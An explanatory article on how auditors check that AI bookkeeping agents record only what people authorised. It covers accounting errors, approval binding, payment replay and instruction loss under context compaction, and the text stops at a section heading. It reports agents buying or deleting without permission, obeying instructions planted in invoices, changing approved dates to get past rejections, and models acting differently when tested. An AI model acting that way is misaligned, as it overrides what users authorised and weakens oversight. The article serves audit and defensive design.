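# Verifying that AI data-entry agents record what they were authorised to record

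## How an AI agent enters data, and what an auditor checks

A data-entry agent is an AI system that uses a language model to read instructions or documents and then writes to a ledger, record system or database through software tools. Companies and public bodies use these agents to post invoices, change customer records and update case files. An auditor verifies this work by comparing the authorisation for an entry with the stored record. The authorisation is a decision to make a particular entry with particular contents, taken by someone entitled to take it. The stored record is the entry as the database holds it after the write. The two can differ even when the agent reports success, the software raises no error and the books balance. Accounting has the oldest methods for finding such differences, and a single supplier invoice shows how they arise.

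### One invoice in the ledger

A manager at a small company receives invoice 1187, dated 28 November, from a supplier, Harrow Ltd, for £4,000 plus £800 of value added tax (VAT). She sends the agent a message authorising it to record the invoice as office equipment, and attaches the invoice. The message is the authorising instruction, and the invoice is the source document, from which the agent takes the contents of the entry.

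The company keeps a ledger, a set of accounts that each track one kind of thing, such as equipment owned, money owed to suppliers or the cost of repairs. A journal entry adds one event to the ledger by listing the accounts it affects and an amount for each. Each amount goes in either the debit column on the left or the credit column on the right. Debits increase accounts for expenses and things the company owns, while credits increase accounts for income, things the company owes and the owners' capital. The correct entry for Harrow's invoice has three lines.

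| Account | Debit | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| Office equipment | £4,000 | |
| Recoverable VAT | £800 | |
| Accounts payable (Harrow Ltd) | | £4,800 |

The £4,000 counts as an asset because the company will use the equipment for years. The £800 is an asset too, since the company can reclaim it from the tax authority. Accounts payable, the total the company owes its suppliers, rises by the full £4,800.

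The columns must agree because the whole ledger rests on one equation:

assets + expenses = liabilities + capital + income

Debits raise the left-hand side and credits raise the right-hand side (a decrease goes in the opposite column). An entry with unequal columns would break the equation, so accounting software will not post it. Even a penny's difference can block an entry. In the notes to a 2025 update of its accounting product, Business Central, Microsoft (2025) listed a fault in which rounding on a foreign-currency purchase invoice stopped the posting, with an error message about inconsistencies in the ledger table.

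### From the instruction to the database row

A language model only produces text, so developers run it inside an ordinary program that acts on its output. The program sends the model its standing instructions, the user's request and a list of tools, each with a name and the values it needs. The model returns either a message or a tool call, which is text in a fixed format that names one tool and fills in its values. If the model returns a tool call, the program runs the tool, adds the result to the text so far and sends everything back to the model. This repeats until the model returns a message instead of a tool call.

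Harrow's invoice might take three tool calls. The program has already extracted the words and figures from the PDF. The model calls a tool that searches the supplier list for "Harrow", and the reply contains a supplier number. A second call fetches the list of accounts, perhaps two hundred names with their codes, office equipment and repairs among them. The third call makes the entry:

```
post_journal(
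  supplier = "Harrow Ltd",  invoice = "1187",  date = "28 November",
  debit    "Office equipment"   4000.00
  debit    "Recoverable VAT"     800.00
  credit   "Accounts payable"   4800.00 )
```

The accounting software handles this much as it would a form from a clerk. It checks that the agent's user account has permission (the technical right to perform this kind of action), that the accounts in the entry exist, that the month is still open and that debits equal credits. Then it opens a database transaction (a group of writes that take effect together or not at all), inserts one row for the entry and one for each of its three lines, and commits, which makes the rows visible to other users and programs. The software returns an entry number, and the model turns that into a sentence such as "Invoice 1187 is booked". The manager reads this sentence but has not seen the rows.

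Commercial products follow the same pattern with more steps. Microsoft's *Payables Agent overview* describes an agent in Business Central that watches a mailbox, imports each PDF attachment, runs text recognition on it, looks for the supplier in the company's list and drafts the invoice lines from past invoices and the chart of accounts. A human supervisor can correct the draft before the agent turns it into a purchase invoice. The agent uses the same screens as a human user, reads their captions and tooltips, and chooses each step as it goes. When the software rejects an input, the agent can read the error message and try another value. This helps when a date is missing, but it also means that the software's checks push the agent towards an entry the software will accept, which may not be the one the manager authorised.

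A database's guarantees do not cover whether anyone should have made a change, as the flashdba blog post *Transactions Assume Intent. Agents Don’t Guarantee It* points out. A committed transaction has four guaranteed properties, known as ACID. They are atomicity (all the writes happen or none do), consistency (the result obeys the database's own rules), isolation (simultaneous transactions do not corrupt one another) and durability (the result survives a crash). In the post's example, an agent mistakes a supplier's invoice for a duplicate and suppresses the payment, when the supplier had resubmitted it for a partly fulfilled order. The change violates no database constraint, and the log shows a valid transaction by a user with the right credentials.

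Scheduled jobs have long posted depreciation and interest overnight with nobody watching, so the blog's claim that a human stood behind every commit for fifty years is overstated. But these jobs apply a rule that somebody set beforehand, which an auditor can examine once and then rely on, whereas an agent chooses the account afresh for every invoice.

### A wrong entry that balances

Suppose that the agent picks the code for repairs.

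| Account | Debit | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| Repairs | £4,000 | |
| Recoverable VAT | £800 | |
| Accounts payable (Harrow Ltd) | | £4,800 |

Both columns still come to £4,800, Harrow will receive the right sum, and the VAT claim is correct. In the equation above, £4,000 has moved from assets to expenses, but both are on the left-hand side, so the equation still balances. The profit figure, however, is wrong. If the company spreads the cost of equipment evenly over four years, the books should charge £1,000 against profit in the first full year. They charge £4,000 instead, so profit is £3,000 too low. The equipment is also missing from the company's list of assets.

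Bookkeepers call this an error of principle, and it long predates AI. AAT Comment, the magazine of a British body for accounting technicians, uses almost the same example, in which new machinery is posted to maintenance and repairs. The usual safeguard at the end of a period, the trial balance, doesn't catch this error. It lists every account's balance and shows whether total debits equal total credits. A school text, SATHEE's *Chapter 06 Trial Balance and Rectification of Errors*, describes it as an arithmetical check, and aCOWtancy's *Nature of accounting errors*, a page for accountancy students, confirms that it still balances after an asset has been posted to the maintenance account. Finding the mistake is harder than correcting it, which takes only a £4,000 debit to office equipment and a £4,000 credit to repairs.

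Error of principle is one of six kinds of mistake that leave the trial balance undisturbed, according to Finlay, in *Errors & Journal Entries (Cambridge (CIE) O Level Accounting)*. All six could happen to invoice 1187:

- Omission: the agent posts nothing.
- Original entry: it misreads the invoice and books £400 plus £80, with a matching credit of £480.
- Complete reversal: the debits and credits change places.
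- Commission: the £4,000 goes to the wrong account of the right class, say vehicles instead of office equipment.
- Principle: the £4,000 goes to an account of the wrong class, as with repairs.
- Compensating errors: two separate mistakes happen to cancel out.

Finlay adds that other checks may expose some of these mistakes, such as the bank reconciliation, which compares the ledger with the bank's own statement. It would expose the misread invoice if the company paid Harrow the full £4,800 but the ledger recorded a payment of £480. If the company paid only £480, the bank statement and the ledger would agree, and the mistake might go unnoticed until Harrow asked for the rest. The reconciliation would not expose the mistake in the repairs entry, because the bank statement shows £4,800 going to Harrow whichever account the company debited. A balanced ledger rules out only mistakes that make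 the two columns disagree, and the software blocks most of those before they reach the ledger.

### What an audit is, and how it differs from a test

An audit is a systematic and independent process of gathering evidence and judging it objectively against stated criteria. The European Union Agency for Railways' glossary entry *Audit* gives this definition, which is the International Organization for Standardization's standard one. For Harrow's invoice, the criterion is what the manager authorised, and the evidence is her message, the invoice and the database rows.

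The best-known kind of audit, that of a company's annual accounts, has a broader aim and is less detailed. Its purpose is to raise users' confidence in the accounts, according to the international standard reproduced in Chartered Accountants Ireland's *Auditing and Assurance Standards and Guidance*. The auditor seeks "reasonable assurance" that the accounts as a whole are free from material misstatement. *Auditor's Responsibilities for the Audit*, from Britain's audit regulator, the FRC, describes this as a high level of assurance but not a guarantee. A misstatement is material if it could reasonably be expected to influence the economic decisions of people who rely on the accounts. In a company with a turnover of £50 million, £4,000 in the wrong account would hardly ever be material. The auditor also studies the company's internal controls to plan the work, but gives no opinion on whether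 they are effective. A clean opinion therefore gives little information about whether an agent booked each invoice as authorised. Checking that requires a narrower, entry-by-entry audit, in which a £4,000 difference counts as a mismatch however large the company is.

Before an agent is used, the developer tests it on prepared cases with known answers and counts how many it gets right. Microsoft's *FAQ for Payables Agent* reports testing of this kind on hundreds of invoice scenarios, in which the company compared the agent's extraction, supplier matching and account suggestions with those of human reviewers, but it gives no scores. A good score is a reason to expect few errors on similar invoices, but it doesn't show whether the entry for invoice 1187 is right, since that entry did not exist during the test.

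Test scores are also an imperfect guide to live work. Rao, Keller and colleagues at the US standards institute NIST give several reasons in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (2026). Testers mostly work in controlled settings that leave out the variety of real use. The same input can produce different outputs on different occasions. Researchers have also found models that detect when they are being evaluated and may therefore behave differently in a test. After three workshops and a review of 87 papers, Rao and colleagues judged that best practices for monitoring AI systems in use are only starting to form. An auditor of an agent's entries is in a somewhat better position, because the entries are ordinary records, which accountants have long checked against invoices.

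### Where finance teams use agents, and with how much authority

Invoice processing is one of the most common uses of AI in finance. The research firm Gartner (2025) found that 37% of finance departments that had adopted AI applied it to accounts payable, though that figure may include software that doesn't use agents. Gartner (2026) surveyed 314 organisations in September and October 2025 and found strong intent to invest in agents, but still described their adoption as early. Some companies have gone much further. Garner Health has nearly 750 employees and four people in accounting. Its finance chief says in CFO Upside's *Where CFOs Draw the Line on AI Authority* that his team runs everything from bank reconciliations to the monthly close through Anthropic's model Claude.

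Estimates of how much work agents do unsupervised depend on the question asked. In a survey of 1,279 finance decision-makers commissioned by the payments company Airwallex in the first quarter of 2026, Forrester found that AI supported 63% of core finance workflows for simple or pre-configured tasks and ran 11% with minimal human input. Accounting Today reported another survey, paid for by the software vendor Maximor AI, under the headline *AI agents managing 25-75% of finance and accounting tasks for many CFOs*, though only about 14% of respondents completely trusted AI to deliver accurate accounting data. Respondents to the Maximor survey may well have counted any AI assistance as an agent "managing" a task, so Forrester's 11% is probably the better guide to unsupervised work.

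Finance departments seem to be giving agents more autonomy. In July 2025 PYMNTS (2025) found no finance chief willing to allow agents substantial or full autonomy. By 2026 Forrester's *Top Agentic AI Use Cases For AP Automation In 2026* described accounts payable as moving towards "supervised autonomy", with some enterprises already letting AI complete particular jobs from start to finish. The two firms asked different people different questions, so their findings don't measure a trend. Use of agents will probably grow, since 54% of finance chiefs in a Deloitte survey cited by CFO Dive made integrating them a priority for 2026.

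The finance chief of Aptitude Software, also speaking to CFO Upside, separates four uses of AI: analysing data, making a recommendation, preparing a journal for a person to approve, and acting autonomously. Microsoft's Payables Agent falls under the third use. According to the FAQ, it drafts invoices but never posts one without explicit human approval, and it works under its own user identity, so the records show which actions were the agent's. Any new supplier it creates is blocked until a person lifts the block. The agent does not match invoices to purchase orders or look for anomalies, so the person who approves the draft has to do both checks.

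Even in this cautious product, the steps that require human approval can change. One version of Microsoft's *FAQ for Payables Agent* calls turning a draft into a purchase invoice a high-risk action with mandatory human approval. Another version lists the same conversion among the steps an administrator can include or exclude, and the overview says Microsoft intends to make some steps optional in time. An auditor therefore needs to know which settings were in force on the day of the entry.

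Xero, which sells accounting software to small businesses, lets its AI record entries before anyone reviews them. Its bank reconciliation feature matches each payment on the bank statement to a bill or assigns it to an account. When its confidence is high, it does this without the user's approval. It bases some of these decisions on how other Xero customers treated similar payments. By August 2026 the feature had reconciled more than 100 million transactions while still in beta, according to Xero's *What's new in Auto Bank Reconciliation* (2026). On its product page, Xero claims that the feature handles over 60% of the transactions it receives, with about 96% accuracy. The accuracy figure is the share of lines that users did not correct, so a wrong line that nobody opened counts as accurate.

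Other vendors leave the choice to the customer. Tipalti lets finance teams pick which payables steps its agent handles alone and which need approval, and the payments platform BILL has a control panel where customers set how much the AI does, as The Paypers' *BILL launches agentic AI tools for SMB finance teams* reports.

Staff may also not follow their company's approval rules. In Medius' *Financial Census 2026* (2026), a survey by another vendor of payables software, 90% of respondents said that their organisation requires human approval for AI decisions. Yet 45% said that their teams often act on AI recommendations without human intervention, and 46% said that nobody had formally documented the approval thresholds. If those answers are even roughly right, an auditor cannot treat an approval rule as evidence that anyone approved a given entry.

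## What the agent was authorised to record

When staff ignore their company's approval rules, an auditor has to look for the decision behind each entry. The decision behind invoice 1187 is easy to find because the manager's message names both the document and the account. In other cases the only evidence is a login that lets the agent post, a click on a draft, or a requester's memory of what she wanted. The auditor then has to decide whether that evidence amounts to authorisation.

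### The shirt nobody agreed to buy

*Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (Luitel, 2026) describes a user who tells a shopping agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent finds one and orders it. When the user disputes the charge, the retailer has a record of an order through her account, the agent's provider has a record of her instruction, and the payment service has a record of the charge. All three records may be accurate, but nothing in them links the charge to the task she gave the agent, so the retailer could reply that she placed the order herself, or changed her mind and sent a second instruction.

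The purchase went through because the agent had permission to access the account. Many websites use OAuth, a standard that lets a user give an application access to her account without sharing her password. Once she approves, which may have been weeks earlier, the application receives an access token that it sends with each request. The retailer checks that the token is valid and completes the sale. It cannot see the instruction not to buy, which is stored with the agent's provider.

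Luitel proposes that the provider turn the request into limits, such as fifteen minutes of searching and no purchase, and ask the user to approve them. The provider then signs a record that binds the limits to the user's account, the agent and the task. Every request includes a random task reference, which also appears in each company's records. The reference doesn't authorise anything by itself, so the retailer also checks the signed record at checkout and refuses the sale because the user approved no purchase. A US Senate bill of July 2026, the AI AGENT Act, would generally require such agents to keep real-time records of their actions, but Luitel notes that it would not expressly require a chain of evidence across companies.

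A bookkeeping agent has the same weakness, since its login may let it post to every account in the ledger. But the remedy is simpler because one company holds both the manager's message and the ledger, so it can store the message's identifier with the entry.

### Permission, intention and approval

An authorisation is a decision about a particular entry. The administrator who gave the agent its user account decided only what it could do in general, not whether it should record invoice 1187, so he gave it a permission rather than an authorisation. An authorisation must also come from someone entitled to give it. If the manager may approve purchases only up to £1,000, her message does not authorise a £4,800 invoice, however clearly she writes it.

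The requester's message determines what the agent was authorised to record, even if she privately intended something else. Suppose the manager was thinking of a repair job but typed "office equipment" by mistake. An agent that uses the office equipment account has recorded what she authorised, and the resulting error in the ledger is hers. An auditor can check her message but not her private intention, and a requester who regrets a purchase has a motive to remember her intention differently.

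No message is complete. The manager did not write, for example, that the amounts were in pounds or that the entry belonged in this company's books. An auditor therefore has to read the message as a competent colleague who knew the company's customs would have read it at the time. The manager's intention counts only as far as that colleague could have recognised it. If two competent colleagues would have chosen different accounts, the message authorised neither choice and the agent should have asked.

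When a person approves a draft, the agent has already chosen the contents. This can be a full authorisation, but it covers only what the approver could see. If her screen showed "Harrow Ltd, invoice 1187, £4,800" and no account, she accepted the debt but did not decide whether the £4,000 was equipment or repairs. (Whether a tired reviewer reads the screen is a separate problem.) Her approval also applies only to that draft, so a later version needs new approval.

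### Fields that an auditor can check

An auditor can test an entry against an authorisation only if the authorisation settles certain fields. For invoice 1187 they might look like this.

| Field | Value | What stays open without it |
|---|---|---|
| Who authorised it | The manager, whose limit is £10,000 | Whether she was entitled to |
| Who may act on it | The payables agent | Whether another agent may use it |
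| Action | Record one purchase invoice | Whether the agent may also pay it |
| Amount | £4,000 plus £800 VAT | Whether a misread figure counts as wrong |
| Counterparty | Harrow Ltd, by supplier number | Which of two similar names is right |
| Account | Office equipment | Equipment or repairs |
| Period | November | Which month's profit changes |
| Expiry | 5 December | Whether an old message still counts |
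| Number of uses | One | Whether a second entry is a duplicate |

A field can hold a limit, such as "up to £5,000", instead of an exact value. The limit must be specific enough for anyone to tell whether an amount falls within it, which rules out "a reasonable amount".

Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-Use Tokens*, give a more formal version for agents that make payments or change data. They first define the identity of an action:

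σ = (P, c, a, R)

P is the user on whose behalf the agent acts, c is the operation, a is the complete set of values passed to it, and R is the thing it changes. An authorisation is then

α = (σ, e, b)

where e is the occasion on which the user confirmed the action and b is the number of times it may take effect. The occasion matters because two authorisations can have identical contents. If the manager approves £50 of petty cash on Monday and another £50 on Tuesday, only e distinguishes the second payment from a duplicate of the first. Xu and colleagues keep the identity of the agent and its session outside σ. Those fields can restrict who uses an authorisation, but a second agent that takes over a half-finished job doesn't gain a fresh one.

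### How "book this as usual" becomes an entry

Managers rarely write messages with nine fields. Suppose this one forwards the invoice with the words "book this as usual". "Book" means record, not pay. "This" refers to the attached invoice, which gives the supplier, the date and the amounts. The agent has to infer the account, the VAT treatment and the period from "as usual", so it searches the ledger for earlier invoices from Harrow. It finds six, all for printer servicing and all posted to the repairs account, and posts this one to repairs too, even though it is for new equipment.

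The agent looked for the usual treatment of this supplier, but the manager meant the usual treatment of this kind of purchase. Her words allow both readings. Translating an instruction into an entry can also fail when the agent reads the instruction correctly. The earlier entries may be wrong, and an agent that drafts from past invoices, as Microsoft's does, may repeat the mistake. The invoice is dated 28 November but may arrive in December, and the company may usually record invoices by date of arrival. The six earlier invoices may have been for about £300 each. If the manager expected another bill of that size, her "as usual" is poor evidence that she accepted one for £4,800.

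Luitel's proposal for shopping agents would help here too. The company keeps the requester's original words, shows her the fields that the agent derived from them, and has her confirm the fields before the agent acts. An auditor can then compare the words with the fields to find errors of translation, and the fields with the stored record to find errors of recording. If the company keeps only the fields, no one can detect an error of translation later. Confirming nine fields for every invoice would take nearly as long as booking it by hand, so it makes more sense to confirm standing rules once and individual invoices only when something about them is new.

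### Tying an approval to exact values

If a manager only tells the agent "Yes, go ahead", the approval is not tied to specific values, and the agent can still change the entry. To tie the approval to the values, the approval software computes a hash of the fields the manager approved, which is a short code that changes if any character of the input changes, and signs it with a key that the agent does not hold. Before posting, the accounting software computes the hash of the entry it has received and compares it with the signed one. If the agent has changed the account to repairs, the hashes differ and the software rejects the entry. According to PYMNTS, finance chiefs are moving approval outside the AI in this way and tying it to the exact amount, recipient and account.

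The comparison needs a standard format because "4,800" and "4800.00" are the same amount but produce different hashes. Xu and colleagues tested conversion to such a format on 324 pairs of equivalent requests and 324 pairs of requests with different effects. The software failed to match 13.9% of the equivalent pairs without rules written for each tool, and 0.9% with them. With the rules, it matched none of the pairs with different effects.

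EU payment law has a binding rule of this kind for transfers, Article 5 of Delegated Regulation 2018/389. It covers strong customer authentication, in which the payer proves her identity in at least two independent ways, such as with a phone and a fingerprint. The bank must make her aware of the amount and the payee, and the authentication code must be specific to both. Changing either invalidates the code. The European Banking Authority points out that the regulation leaves the technical method open.

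Article 5 supplements the payment services directive PSD2, which the EU is about to replace. The Council adopted its position on the new package on 29 October 2026, according to Legal 500's *EU PSD3/PSR* (2026), and Parliament has provisionally scheduled its vote for 14 December. Most of the new rules would apply only from late 2028 or 2029, according to The Paypers' *PSD3 and PSR clear ECON, fraud rules due from late 2028* (2026), so the article should remain in force at least until then.

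The rule is too narrow for checking a ledger. It covers only the amount and the payee, so a payment of £4,800 to Harrow passes whichever account the company debits. When a payer approves a batch of transfers, the code need only be specific to the total and the list of payees. As worded, the article does not require the code to fix each payee's share, so two suppliers' amounts could be swapped without altering the total or the names.

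Google's Agent Payments Protocol, AP2, applies similar binding to purchases by agents through mandates, which are digital records signed so that any later change can be detected. A checkout mandate goes to the merchant, and a payment mandate authorises the payment. Each has an open and a closed form. The open checkout mandate sets out the user's limits, such as "a white shirt under $30", before the agent has chosen anything, and the closed one authorises a single finalised checkout. AP2's *core concepts*, which describes an earlier version, lists what a signed basket contained, including the payer, the payee, the products, the destination, the amount and the currency. AP2 also requires a "trusted surface", a screen where the user gives informed consent before signing.

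A closed checkout mandate can carry the agent's authorisation instead of the user's. The user's decision is then recorded in the open mandate, and an auditor has to check the purchase against that mandate's limits. In the shirt case, the user would not have signed a mandate to buy, so a merchant that required one would have refused the order. Luitel adds that AP2 does not specify who bears the loss in a dispute, how long each company must keep its records, or how anyone retrieves them later.

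### Changes and repeats after approval

Suppose the manager approves the Harrow draft with the date 28 November, but a colleague closes the November books before the agent posts it. The software rejects the entry. The agent reads the error message, changes the date to 1 December and posts the entry. The log shows an approval followed by a posting, and the supplier, amount and account all match what the manager approved. But the company's debt to Harrow is recorded in December instead of November, which puts it in the wrong year's accounts if the company's financial year ends in November.

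Xu and colleagues included changes of this kind in 282 prepared workflows. A check that confirmed the action was authorised at the outset, but did not compare the values later, let every altered request through. Binding the approval to the complete values stopped all of them.

An approval can also be used twice. Suppose the manager approves a payment of £4,800 to Harrow. The bank makes the payment, but its reply gets lost, so the agent asks to pay again. Many systems issue a single-use token for each approved action and reject any token that has already been used. But if the system issues a new token for the second request, the payment goes through again even though the manager approved only one, and Harrow receives £9,600. Xu and colleagues call this semantic replay.

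Researchers tested how often agents repeat a request by running three families of models on 282 high-risk actions with uncertain outcomes. The agents made an equivalent second request in 39.8% of 10,152 runs. The rate was 58% when the acknowledgement got lost, 46% after a timeout, 31% after an ambiguous reply, and 24% when the job passed to another agent or restarted. The rate should be far lower in ordinary work, where most requests receive a clear reply, because every run in the test contained an uncertain outcome. The 39.8% figure also doesn't measure duplicate payments. A repeated request does harm only if the system acts on it, and the agent is right to try again if the bank never made the first payment.

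A good control therefore has to allow the retry while preventing a second payment. Xu and colleagues keep a permanent record of each approval and its remaining uses. Before the software contacts the bank, it marks one use as "prepared" and attaches an idempotency key, an identifier that makes a repeated request take effect only once. Any retry carries the same key. A bank that recognises the key returns the earlier result, and the software marks the use as "committed". In 12,000 tests in which they killed and restarted the process at various points, no duplicate occurred as long as the receiving system honoured the key, but duplicates appeared when it did not. An auditor should ask whether the bank or ledger honours these keys.

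### When a summary drops the instruction

An agent can lose even a clear authorisation during a long session, because a language model can process only a limited amount of text at once. When a session nears that limit, the surrounding program has a model summarise the history and replaces the history with the summary. This step, called compaction, tends to preserve the goal and the state of the work but can omit an instruction such as "show me before you post".

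Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, tested this with an email inbox. They asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion and told it not to act until the user said so. In 100 sessions, it deleted nothing before compaction. After compaction, a scripted message prompted it to continue but did not authorise any deletion. The agent then deleted emails in 30 sessions: 28 of the 75 where the summary had dropped the instruction (about 37%) and 2 of the 25 where the summary had kept it (8%).

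The researchers then built a larger test, CONPACT, with 15 constraints and three kinds of long history (chat, tool use and online research). The summarising methods kept 17% of the constraints on average. One commercial model, GPT-5.4-mini, kept 98% in its best setting and 6.7% in its worst. Two methods that shorten text without writing a summary kept almost none. No method kept more than 28.6% of a separate set of 126 constraints that people had written into real software requests.

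These figures don't measure how often an invoice agent loses its instructions. In the main test, each constraint appeared once, at the start of a history of about 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), and the researchers assembled many of the histories from separate sessions. In one setting, retention reached about 90% when the history was only 10,000 tokens long. The researchers also left out the largest models because of the cost. An agent that starts a new session for each invoice may never reach compaction. The danger is greater for an agent that works through a month's mailbox in a single session, with the manager's limits at the top.

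The loss is also hard to notice from the summary alone. *Lost in Context Compaction* describes constraints that vanish silently, and outright contradictions seem rare. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) examined 269 constraints from coding sessions and found that the next summary contradicted only 3.

Repeating the instruction after compaction reduced the deletions in the inbox test from 30 sessions to 13. Wang and colleagues had better results in the larger test, where they kept over 90% of constraints by using a small model that reads only the user's messages, copies any constraints into a separate list and attaches the list to each summary. A model can still disobey a constraint in its context, so Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, argue for keeping approvals, and the count of their uses, in a store that the agent cannot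 modify. For the auditor, the agent's lapse does not change what the user authorised, so the deletions were unauthorised, and the user's original message is the evidence.

### Orders in documents, conflicts, old rules and signed notes

Harrow's invoice might include the line "Our bank details have changed. Update your records before paying." Harrow has no authority over the company's supplier list, so this line is a claim for somebody at the company to check, not an authorisation. But when the manager told the agent to record the invoice, she authorised it to enter the invoice's number, date and amounts. For each field, an auditor can ask whether the person giving the instruction authorised the agent to take the value from the document. The manager did so for the amounts, but she did not mention bank details.

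A language model receives both the manager's message and the invoice as text, and can treat the invoice as if it had the manager's authority. Shah and Kathrotia report that on InjecAgent, a 2024 benchmark of instructions planted in material that agents read, an agent followed the planted instructions in about a quarter of cases. Newer models may do better. Software that checks authority can fail in the same way if the text it checks is labelled with the wrong source. When Xu and colleagues deliberately labelled outside text as coming from the user, 9,020 of 9,584 test cases ended in an unsafe action. An agent's long-term memory can also keep a claim but lose its source when old notes are condensed, so that "Harrow's bank details have changed" looks like something the company had established itself. Shah and Kathrotia cite tests in which sources were lost this way in 48 of 49 combinations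 of memory system and model.

Instructions that seem to conflict often concern different fields. Suppose a manager asks the agent to record an invoice for less than £5,000 as office equipment, but the finance director has ruled that all purchases below that amount count as expenses. If the manager may approve purchases and the director sets accounting policy, the agent is authorised to record the manager's invoice as an expense. If two people have equal authority over the same field and neither gives way, the field has no authorised value, and the agent should stop and ask.

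When one person changes her mind, her new message replaces only the parts of the old one that it addresses. "Make it December" changes the month but not the account. Shah and Kathrotia describe a system built on this principle, which withdraws only the permissions that depended on the revised words. In tests with three models on two tasks, the system improved both safety and task completion. The auditor should apply the instruction in force when the agent wrote the entry. A message sent on Tuesday cannot make Monday's entry unauthorised, although someone may have to correct the entry because of it.

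Old standing rules are harder to assess. Suppose a bookkeeper told the agent three years ago to post every Harrow invoice to repairs, because Harrow only serviced printers then. The bookkeeper has since left. If he was entitled to set the rule and nobody has withdrawn it, the repairs entry for the new equipment is authorised. The auditor should record a match and report the rule as defective. Recording a mismatch would blame the agent for following its instructions and leave the rule in place, so the next equipment invoice would also be posted to repairs. An expiry date on the rule would have forced someone to review it.

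A pattern the agent infers from past entries is not a standing rule, because nobody decided on it. The same applies when Xero's software chooses an account based on how other customers treated similar payments. A customer who switches the feature on allows it to post, and perhaps accepts some errors, but has not decided that this payment belongs in that account. Unless someone approves the line later, nobody has authorised the choice of account.

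An AI scribe listens to a medical consultation and drafts the clinical note. The clinician reads and signs it, and the clinic deletes the recording. She was entitled to sign and could see the whole text, so the stored note matches its authorisation if it is identical to the one she signed. It may still give the wrong dose or leave out an allergy that the patient mentioned. Her signature makes her responsible for the note but is only weak evidence that it agrees with the conversation, especially where something is missing, because nothing on the screen would remind her of it. Without the recording, an auditor can compare the note only with indirect evidence such as the prescription, test orders or the patient's own account. If the clinic kept recordings for even a few weeks, an auditor could compare a sample of notes with what the patient and clinician said.

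## What it means for a record to match its authorisation

Once an auditor has established what the manager authorised, she can compare it with what the agent changed. She hardly needs a rule for deciding whether a single entry matches a single message, but she does need one for a month's invoices, because she will find entries that nobody asked for, amounts that differ by a penny, and correct entries that the agent made by breaking the company's procedures.

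### A definition

Let A be the set of entries that people authorised, and let D be the set of all changes that the agent made to the stored data. The records match the authorisations if the auditor can pair off the two sets so that:

- every item in A has exactly one partner in D
- every item in D has exactly one partner in A
- partners agree in every field that the authorisation settles

Items with identical contents count separately, so the manager's two £50 petty cash approvals are two items in A, and two identical entries in D are correct. A standing rule adds an item to A each time it applies, so a rule about Harrow's invoices adds ten items if ten invoices arrive.

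The auditor should take D from the database, not from the agent's account of its work. D also has to cover every table the agent can write to. If the agent posts invoice 1187 correctly but also changes Harrow's bank details, an auditor who checks only the journal will find a perfect match.

D includes changes that the agent later undid. Suppose the agent posts the invoice to repairs, notices the mistake, reverses the entry and reposts the invoice to office equipment. The account balances end up right, but D has three entries and A has one. A standing rule may authorise the agent to reverse its own mistakes, but nobody authorised the first posting, so the auditor should report a mismatch that the agent corrected.

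She also has to decide which entry to pair with which authorisation. She can usually do this by supplier number and invoice number. But if the agent types invoice number 1187 as 1178, strict pairing leaves both the authorisation and the entry unmatched, so one typing error counts as two mismatches. If she then tries to pair leftover items by supplier, amount and date, she finds a single wrong value. Either method is defensible, but she should choose one before she starts because the choice affects the error rate.

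### Seven kinds of mismatch

A record can fail to match its authorisation in only a few ways. An item in A without a partner is an omission. An item in D without a partner is a duplicate if it repeats an entry that has a partner, and otherwise it is an unauthorised extra. Where partners disagree, the auditor can name the mismatch after the field that differs: a wrong value, a wrong account, a wrong period or a wrong evidence link (the field that identifies the source document).

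Auditors of annual accounts work from an older list of claims about transactions, which they call assertions and test one by one. PCAOB's *AS 1105*, the American standard on audit evidence, explains that a company's management makes such claims, explicitly or implicitly, when it presents its accounts as fair. ACCA, a professional body for accountants, reproduces the international wording. Occurrence means that the recorded transactions happened and pertain to the company. Completeness means that the books contain every transaction they should, and accuracy means that the amounts and other data are appropriate. The Corporate Finance Institute's *assertions in auditing* also lists cut-off (each transaction is in the correct period) and classification (each is in the proper category).

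| Mismatch | What the agent does with invoice 1187 | Assertion that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | Posts nothing | Completeness |
| Wrong value | Posts £400 plus £80 | Accuracy |
| Wrong account | Debits repairs | Classification |
| Wrong period | Dates the entry 1 December | Cut-off |
| Duplicate | Posts the invoice twice, perhaps after a retry | Occurrence |
| Unauthorised extra | Adds a £150 delivery charge that Harrow never made | Occurrence |
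| Wrong evidence link | Attaches the PDF of another invoice | None |

The figures in the last row are right, so no assertion fails. The mismatch still matters because anyone who later checks the £4,800 will open the wrong document and find a different amount.

A deeper difference between the two lists is that occurrence concerns what happened, while a match concerns what someone decided. Suppose the agent finds a second, genuine Harrow invoice in the mailbox and posts it without any instruction or standing rule that covers it. The purchase took place, so the occurrence assertion holds, but the entry has no partner in A. Suppose instead that Harrow never delivered the equipment and the manager authorised the entry anyway. The agent's entry matches her authorisation, but the books show a purchase that did not occur. An auditor who finds this should report it as the manager's error.

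### Clark and Wilson's model

In 1987 David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accountancy firm Ernst & Whinney published a model of data integrity. They argued that computer security research had concentrated on the secrecy that the defence establishment wanted and had neglected businesses' need for correct records. The *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems* (Katzke and Ruthberg, 1989) summarises the model and specialists' responses to it.

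The model covers two kinds of consistency. Data are internally consistent if they agree with one another. In a ledger, for example, debits equal credits, and individual supplier balances add up to the accounts payable total. Data are externally consistent if they agree with the world outside the computer. The University of Cambridge's *Commercial Security* gives the examples of checking a stock list by counting the stock and checking a ledger against the money the company holds.

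To protect internal consistency, Clark and Wilson allow users to change important data only through approved programs called transformation procedures. Each program carries out a well-formed transaction, meaning a change that takes the data from one valid state to another and happens completely or not at all. Their example is double-entry bookkeeping. Data from outside are untrusted, and a transformation procedure must either convert them into valid data or reject them. Other programs, called integrity verification procedures, check that the stored data are in a valid state.

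In the Harrow case, the journal rows are the protected data and the posting function is the transformation procedure. The PDF and the manager's message are untrusted input. A nightly job that totals the accounts would be an integrity verification procedure.

The agent is best classed with the users. The summary in Katzke and Ruthberg contrasts systems, which designers can program in advance to behave predictably, with people, who are not particularly predictable. A data-entry agent runs on a computer, but it chooses an account much as a clerk does, and nobody can certify that it will always choose correctly. On this reading, its tool calls are untrusted input, however well it performed in testing.

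### Why a database cannot check the authorisation by itself

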